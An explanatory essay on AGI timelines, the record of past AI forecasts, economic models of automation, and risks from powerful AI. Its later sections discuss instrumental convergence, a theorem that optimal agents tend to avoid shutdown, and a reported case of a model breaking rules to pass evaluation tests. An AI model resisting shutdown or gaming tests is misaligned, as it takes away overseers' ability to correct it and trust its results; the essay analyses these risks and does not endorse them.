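*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That is some evidence against these worries, although Anthropic withheld the details. Davidson made only a small change to the third step and concluded that an intelligence explosion "could go either way". Even without an explosion, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

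Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo discuss a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding much better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and human data. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect these gains to continue through many tenfold improvements. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of such a singularity within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, summarises Erdil's view as about a 20% chance that such a singularity produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

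Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, 13 years after the AI Futures Project's date for SAR. Part of the gap comes from the different thresholds, since full automation covers far more than AI research. Erdil still expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online video game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Patel has moved closer to Kokotajlo's position. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls thinking earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's view changed partly because AI progressed rapidly in areas where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics. Patel argues that AI research is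 similar, because researchers can measure whether a new method improves a model.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader, Cindy Wu, who argued that defining a good measure is most of the work. A model may learn to score well on a poor measure without becoming more capable, and good measures need data that someone must create. Patel replies that several measures of general ability already exist, such as how well a model predicts unseen text and how quickly it masters a new video game.

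Patel cites a study with the Princeton student Jerry Han, which found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. Patel infers that AI researchers can make such improvements without being experts in other fields, so an automated researcher could make them too.

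The reply is only partly convincing. OpenAI's recent jump in predicting unseen text brought no matching jump in broad measures of capability, so an automated researcher could rapidly improve text prediction without making AI generally more capable at the same rate. Choosing research projects also takes judgement, which is hard to check by computer, and recent models have been weak at it. Patel accepts that current AI is still worse than people at almost everything in the economy, and says that an AI that can solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't do the job of Patel's video editor.

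## How past forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts of what AI would be able to do within a year or two have mostly underestimated how fast it would improve. Until AGI exists, the only forecasts of its arrival that can be scored are those whose predicted dates have passed, and all of those were too early.

### The early optimists

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". AGIRecord, a website that tracks such predictions, attributes the line to a 1965 book and lists it as wrong since 1985. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced early forecasts to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do, but he did not predict the end of human work. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work,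 some problem solving and jobs that involve dealing with people face to face.

I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, 16 years later. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, 24 years away, give or take ten years.

Some of the best-known predictions from this period are unreliably sourced. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. The same article described a robot as able to explore the moon for months on its own, but the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

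Most computer scientists were more cautious than Simon. In the 1972 poll that Donald Michie published, 27% expected a computer with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Still, more than half expected it by 2022.

### A famous finding and its correction

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They reported that 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert ones put its arrival 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that experts did no better than non-experts.

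That conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column labelled "expert authority", which described how each person had reached a prediction. An expert who relied on a model or an argument could therefore count as a non-expert. Several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that AI Impacts could find the error only because the data were public.

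When AI Impacts (2015) sorted predictions made since 2000 by the predictor's field, the median date was 2033 for people working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers, although these groups had only 13 and 16 people. Armstrong's reanalysis found that 54% of the AGI group's predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. AI Impacts also found that public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with surprising views are keener to publicise them. Famous failed predictions may therefore make the field look more overoptimistic than it was.

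The mistake doesn't affect Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical argument. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets that kind of practice at predicting AGI. They also argued that people can predict the results of steady work much better than they can predict when a new insight will come, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### Recent forecasts of AI progress

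In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions that had been settled. Four of these were about AI's results on well-known tests. This table gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened.

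| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated progress in clean hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't sceptical about all technology. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple program that extended current trends.

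AI experts don't always forecast AI progress more accurately than others do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which they underestimated progress by more than other forecasters did.

Todd compared forecasts with the latest results for the 18 months to October 2026, using figures from an article published in March 2025 and from the LEAP panel, which Todd joined that August. The forecasts were from superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company leaders and Todd. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

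| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
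| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's scoring is informal and covers only a handful of measures, but it reveals the common mistake of assuming that equal improvements in ability produce equal rises in a test score. A better scale is the log-odds of a score p, which is ln(p/(1 − p)). The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in November 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025, an increase of 3.5 in log-odds over 13 months. Another year at that pace would have taken it to 94% by the end of 2026, and it reached that level in September.

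Forecasters were also too cautious about time horizons. In LEAP's eighth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to predict the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The longest measured horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos preview.

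Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 over the rest of 2026 takes 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the trend. The faster rate of one every four months would have given about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. The experts also gave a median date of 2030 for an 8-hour horizon, and superforecasters gave 2028. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about 8 hours, as its 50% horizon suggests, AI has already reached that milestone.

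Small tests can exaggerate such misses. In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But the test had only 15 problems, according to a comment on that report. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had together already solved three.

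Some forecasters did well on AI benchmarks. The 421 people in the online survey of winter 2024–25 gave a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. According to Epoch AI, they were also nearly right about a test of machine-learning research and slightly too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

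### Milestones in the surveys of researchers

Katja Grace has surveyed AI researchers about when AI will be able to do particular tasks. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance that AI would translate languages as well as an untrained but fluent person by 2024, write high-school essays by 2026 and drive trucks by 2027. Translation arrived roughly on time, and language models could write the essays in 2022, about four years early. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* noted in 2023 that AI still couldn't fold laundry or master the video game Angry Birds, both of which researchers had expected by then. It judged the forecasts for all 32 tasks "just right" overall.

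The blog Planned Obsolescence says that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. A survey can still be accurate on average even if the dates it gives are too late for writing and too early for housework.

The surveys' definition of "feasible" also makes some missed forecasts hard to interpret. AI Impacts told respondents that a task was feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year "if they chose to". AI may have missed the forecast date for Angry Birds only because no leading lab tried very hard.

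The largest known miss is in a December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts has published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026, about 28 years before that. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

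### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. The number of radiologists in the US rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but they are weaker evidence about whether AI can read scans better than radiologists, because hospitals might need more radiologists even if it can.

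Only one of the ledger's five settled predictions came true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance. The four that failed were Hinton's, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code.

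The ledger makes company leaders look worse than Todd's findings do. But it covers the loudest predictions, and any that miss their deadline are counted as failures, while Todd also considers whether the event happened soon afterwards. Company leaders may therefore be fairly good at predicting what will happen, but poor at predicting the year.

*AI 2027* also predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred. Todd cites its creators' estimate that events have moved 70–90% as quickly as in the scenario. If that pace continues, developments that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029.

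### Predictions that nobody can score

The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. It says that each prediction should have "a named event, a threshold, a deadline", but one of the nine entries in *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads only "AGI 2027" and gives no threshold.

Without a definition of AGI, one honest judge might accept a superhuman AI researcher while another insisted on HLMI. Another entry on the list is much easier to check: an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without a model upgrade.

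A single probability is hard to score even if the event is well defined. Todd's 7% doesn't become a mistake because the event happened, since 7% of events given a 7% chance should happen. It takes many forecasts to show that somebody's probabilities are too low. Results that depend on the same advance count for less as evidence. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the superforecasters' answers would have implied a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen. But better language models helped with all of them, so they are closer to one surprise than four.

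Overconfidence is sometimes visible before the results are in. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and so scattered that no possible answer could fall inside more than half of them. At least some of those people must have been far too confident, whatever the answer turns out to be.

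### Whether AGI dates should move earlier

The simplest argument for earlier dates is that many forecasts depend on an assumed rate of progress. Anyone who expected time horizons to double every seven months, and now sees them doubling every four months, has to bring the date forward or find a new reason to keep the old one. Putting measured growth rates into Davidson's computing model moved its median from 2043 to 2030. The errors extend beyond tests to spending, since customers spent far more on AI than most forecasters expected.

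Some published forecasts also predate the strongest evidence. LEAP's experts gave their median of 2050 before the mathematical breakthroughs of summer and autumn 2026. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 only from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale where 8 means a technology as important as electricity.

People who predict AI's test scores well don't necessarily know when AGI will arrive. In the online survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 made forecasts for 2025 that were about as accurate as those of people who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that people may agree about how fast scores will rise but disagree about what the scores mean. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

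The 2022 tournament shows how little a good near-term record can change an AGI forecast. Experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. Somebody who trusted the groups equally would have said 5%. If we treat the four AI results as a single surprise, to which experts gave 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%, that person should now put about 72% of their trust in the experts. Their forecast rises only to

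0.72 × 9% + 0.28 × 1% ≈ 6.8%

Even complete trust in the experts would give only 9%. A larger change needs a direct argument that the new abilities bring AGI closer.

According to Muehlhauser, some early researchers believed that a program that played great chess would reveal the core of human intelligence. The evidence from today's AI systems is stronger because it covers programming, mathematics and paid work as well as games. It is a good reason to expect a superhuman AI researcher sooner, but a much weaker reason to expect HLMI sooner, because most of it still concerns work on a computer.

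## What reaching general AI would mean for society

The economic effect of general AI depends heavily on whether it can automate all work or only computer work. Standard growth models predict explosive growth if machines can do everything workers do, but a much smaller change if some tasks still require people.

### Growth when workers can be copied

A company can order more machines within months, but it takes about twenty years to raise and educate a worker. Each extra machine is worth less when there are too few workers to run it. If AI could do the workers' jobs, companies could invest in machines and digital workers together, and the extra output would pay for a larger investment the next year.

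*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year. At 30% a year, output doubles every 2.6 years, compared with every 35 years at 2%.

Part of their argument concerns new ideas, which everybody can use at once. They use estimates in which doubling research resources eventually makes the economy about 1.25 times as productive. If doubling the machines and digital workers also directly multiplies output by more than 1.6, doubling everything more than doubles output, since 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, and the growth rate keeps rising.

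Growth could be explosive even without new ideas if digital workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, which took about $15,000 worth of hardware in 2023. If AI software were as efficient as a brain and a country invested a fifth of its output, as Western countries often have, their model gives growth of about 30% a year. If the country invested a tenth, a digital worker would have to cost less than about $5,600 for growth that fast. These figures cover computing and electricity, but not the robot body that a digital builder or nurse would also need.

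Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about an even chance of widespread automation and explosive growth by 2100. They think regulation could prevent it, and so could shortages of things that investment can't quickly supply, such as land and energy.

### How one manual task limits output

Suppose a house takes 900 hours of desk work, such as design and permits, and 100 hours of wiring. AI then becomes able to do the desk work instantly and for free. If all the desk workers retrain as electricians, the same workforce can build ten times as many houses. If none of them retrain, it can build no more than before. In both cases, making the AI better at desk work would not increase the number of houses built.

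Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call tasks like the wiring "weak links". They calculate how much total output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

output after / output before = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that now pays for those tasks, and σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is 0, more of one task can't make up for the shortage at all, as in the example of the houses when nobody retrains. The formula applies when σ is below 1.

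| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | +0.7% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | +14% | +50% | +238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, based on historical data. Infinitely productive cognitive work would then raise output by less than a fifth.

They also simulate automation over time. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the present trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In the simulation, incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people remain essential to some tasks.

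So the disagreement is mostly about whether and when machines will take over the last few tasks. A superhuman AI researcher would leave many weak links in place, at least until it helped to build better robots, whereas high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would remove nearly all of them.

Economists expect much less than explosive growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey of 69 leading economists, who gave a 14% chance that by 2030 AI would run businesses as well as a competent chief executive and robots would do nearly all household and industrial tasks. Even in that case, their median forecast was growth of 3.5% a year, with an 80% range for 2050 of 1% to 7%. Some pointed out that power plants and factories take years to build, and that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. These are good reasons to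 expect a delay, but weaker reasons to expect only 3.5% growth in 2050, twenty years after robots could do nearly all household and industrial tasks.

### Wages and ownership

Faster growth doesn't guarantee higher wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. In that economy, wages approach the value of the computing power that could replace the worker. If an accountant earns $80,000 and the computers needed to do the same work would be worth $20,000 in other uses, the accountant's pay would eventually fall to about $20,000.

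Other workers may gain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that total wages in Restrepo's model never fall below their pre-AGI level. But those wages become a tiny share of the economy. Workers now receive about two thirds of GDP. If total wages stayed the same while output grew tenfold, that share would fall below 7%, and most of the rest would go to whoever owned the computers.

Many people might keep their present jobs. Restrepo suggests that companies may never bother to automate much of what people do now, because growth doesn't depend on it and computing power would be worth more elsewhere (Fortune, 2026). These jobs would be secure, but their pay would not grow as fast as the economy.

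Other models produce different results. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages rise, stagnate or collapse, depending on the scenario. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), wages rise at first and then stagnate if tasks are hard to substitute for one another, but can grow without limit if substitution is easier. In the first case, the scarcity of human work encourages companies to automate more of it, so wages stagnate even though human work should be most valuable when nothing can replace it.

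In the scenario with rapid AI progress, the economists expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

### From goals to loss of control

Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open what the goals are. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure, would pursue any reward equally well, whether for curing diseases or collecting round pebbles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general idea as the *orthogonality thesis*: in principle, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.

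Armstrong explains in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't do much to achieve it. Armstrong defends a version that excludes such goals. Anyone who denies this version must accept the implausible claim that some goal is so incompatible with intelligence that a highly motivated society, given a million years and huge resources, could not build an intelligent machine to pursue it.

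The thesis is about which machines are possible, not which ones companies will build. Engineers try to give their systems useful goals, so harmful goals may still be rare. Armstrong cautions designers only that making a system more intelligent doesn't guarantee good goals.

A goal that seems harmless can also be dangerous because some things help with almost any goal, an idea called *instrumental convergence*. An AI trying to prove a theorem, cure a disease or make money can work faster with more computers, and it can't reach its goal if somebody switches it off. Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turned the whole planet, including its people, into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

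### A theorem about seeking power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this idea. For example, a robot vacuum at a junction can go left into a cupboard, where its owner will switch it off for good, or right into a hall, from which it can go to the kitchen or the bedroom and stay there. Only the reward at its final location matters.

There are six ways to distribute rewards of 1, 5 and 9 among the cupboard, kitchen and bedroom. In four of them, the 9 is in the kitchen or the bedroom, so the best policy is to turn right. In the other two, the vacuum should go to the cupboard and let the owner switch it off. The result is the same for any three different numbers. If the hall led to a thousand rooms instead of two, turning right would be best in 1,000 of every 1,001 cases.

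Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and measure it by the best reward an agent can get from its position, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each location has a random reward between 0 and 1, the vacuum's power is 1/2 in the cupboard, where it has no choice, and 2/3 in the hall, where it can choose the better of two rooms. Turning right therefore increases its power.

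The theorem covers many larger environments in which an agent can be shut down or destroyed. In the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player that survives can reach thousands of other situations. For most reward functions, the best long-term policy is to avoid being caught, even if the reward is unrelated to the game's usual score.

But counting reward functions doesn't tell us which one a designer will choose. The vacuum's owner can put the 9 in the cupboard. The theorem is also about the best possible policies, which real systems rarely find. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends it to many agents that don't choose perfectly, as long as changing their settings can direct them towards different outcomes. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the theory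 applies to trained systems only insofar as they optimise the reward used in training.

### Whether trained systems want anything

Many critics doubt that trained systems do this. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward, but it need not produce a system that wants reward. A robot vacuum rewarded for clean floors may learn only to steer towards dust. Even a system that does have a goal may have a narrow one. An assistant that cares only about answering the current question gains nothing from more computers next year.

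This objection is stronger for systems that answer questions than for agents that carry out long projects. Companies want AI that can run a business or a research programme for months, and such an agent has to plan ahead, obtain resources and deal with interruptions. Whether it would resist being switched off depends on what other goals it learned in training.

The current evidence is mixed. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 without taking over any of the world's computers, so a system can be extremely capable at a task without pursuing it at all costs. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules to pass some of METR's tests, which suggests that training can produce systems that pursue a score instead of what their designers intended. The language model that collected useless keys in a maze may only have been copying a habit from human writing. None of these cases shows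 an AI seeking lasting power over people.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers which of eleven traits at least some of the best AI systems would have by 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait the median respondent considered less likely than not.

### Who would hold general AI

AI that always obeyed its owners could still be dangerous if it had very few owners. Only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models, and running millions of digital workers would take a huge number of chips. So the first general AI would probably belong to one of these companies, and that company's government might be able to take control of the AI.

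Dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Machines that did their jobs would remove this limit on a dictator's power. In the 2023 survey, 73% of researchers said authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% said the same of AI making economic inequality worse. The economists expect that if AI progresses rapidly, the richest tenth of Americans will own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a share they last held in 1939.

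The advantage of reaching general AI first would depend on how fast AI was improving. If automated research made progress ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. A company or state might use such a lead to take over markets or gain a military advantage before anyone could catch up.

Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and may be able to steal the model itself. Theft would prevent a monopoly, but it would also give each side a reason to hurry and spend less time on safety.

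Making powerful AI available to everyone would have its own risks. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that the weak links that delay AI's benefits may also make its dangers arrive sooner, because an economy needs all of its essential parts to work, while an attacker has to break only one. An AI that was superhuman only at programming would do little for growth, but it could help a criminal hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

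### What researchers and forecasters expect

In the 2023 survey, 68% of AI researchers thought that good long-term outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but many also saw a real chance of disaster. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Among the optimists, 48% gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance, while 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

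The wording of the question made some difference. When it covered extremely bad outcomes in general, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. When it was specifically about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, 41% to 51% did, depending on the version.

These answers are even harder to check than forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%.

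In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale that compares it with earlier technologies. The table shows the average probability panelists gave to each of the top three levels.

| AI's importance by 2040 | Example of that level | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
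| Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The experts therefore gave a 70% chance that AI would be at least as important as electricity. The scale measures the size of AI's effect, not whether it is good. When asked separately about AI's effect on the US over the next 20 years, 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected it to be positive.

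### AI as normal technology

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the world much as electricity did, over several decades and with people remaining in control. People who hold this view can accept that AI will become very capable, but they think its effects will come slowly because organisations have to change how they work, and laws, safety requirements and habits limit how quickly they can do so.

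This view has some historical support. Several of the economists noted that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Companies may also have to spend heavily on training and reorganisation before they see any benefit.

The same reasoning applies to the dangers of AI. Sarma and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a new ability to cause harm changes the balance between attackers and defenders only if attackers can overcome the practical obstacles to using it. For example, someone who learns from a model how to make a weapon still needs the materials and a laboratory.

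So far, the economic evidence fits this view better than the evidence from AI research does. AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, but companies have adopted it faster than most forecasters expected, and it has already accelerated research at Anthropic. The comparison with electricity is also limited, because a sufficiently general AI, unlike an electric motor, could do much of the work of redesigning workplaces to use it. Laws and public distrust would still slow its adoption.

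### What to do if AGI is two years away, or thirty

Some preparations are worthwhile whenever AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments hire technical experts, learn to test AI systems, track their abilities and set up ways to coordinate with other countries. Even if AGI took thirty years, these measures would help governments deal with ordinary AI.

Other policies depend on the date. If AGI is two years away, companies need to secure their models against theft now, and governments need emergency plans for large job losses. School reform would come too late. If AGI is thirty years away, there is time to change education, train safety researchers and see which jobs disappear before deciding how to help workers. Strict rules written today might by then apply to a kind of AI that nobody uses.

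The value of retraining depends on how quickly AI advances. Retraining was the economists' most popular policy, with 71.8% in favour, and it makes sense if AI replaces some occupations slowly while others grow. If machines learn the new jobs as quickly as people do, retrained workers will have no jobs to move into and will need income from another source. Sarma and colleagues warn that better unemployment insurance and similar programmes take years to set up, so a government that waits for mass unemployment will act too late.

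They suggest agreeing in advance on events that would make governments reconsider. One is AI completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks. GPT-6 Astra can already finish some tasks that take a person a week, so if METR's trend continues, this could happen during 2027, at least for tasks with clear instructions.

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called for AI companies to pause or greatly slow development of the most advanced models, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and believe companies are not on track to make it safe. If its goals were wrong and a company used it to build its successors, people might lose the chance to correct the mistake.

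One argument against a pause is that it would delay medical and scientific benefits. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can count the innovations that strict rules prevent. They also warn that badly designed regulation can favour large companies and concentrate power among a few of them, and that the danger of catastrophe can be used to justify almost any precaution.

A pause would also be hard to enforce. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that stopping AI-driven growth would probably require lasting global coordination, while the rewards for breaking an agreement would be large and the cost of training AI would keep falling. If only the most careful companies stopped, the others would take the lead.

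Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. But that was in 2023, when the same researchers gave only a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027.

The argument for a pause doesn't require certainty about 2027. If there is a substantial chance that AI will soon take over AI research, waiting for proof could mean acting after the most dangerous step. That is a strong reason to negotiate an agreement now and work out how to verify it, since both take time. Starting the pause immediately is harder to justify, because the case for it depends much more on METR's estimate for a single company and on whether competitors would stop too. If AGI is thirty years away, a pause today would do most of its harm long before the danger arrived,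 and the safety researchers it was meant to help would have only today's systems to study.
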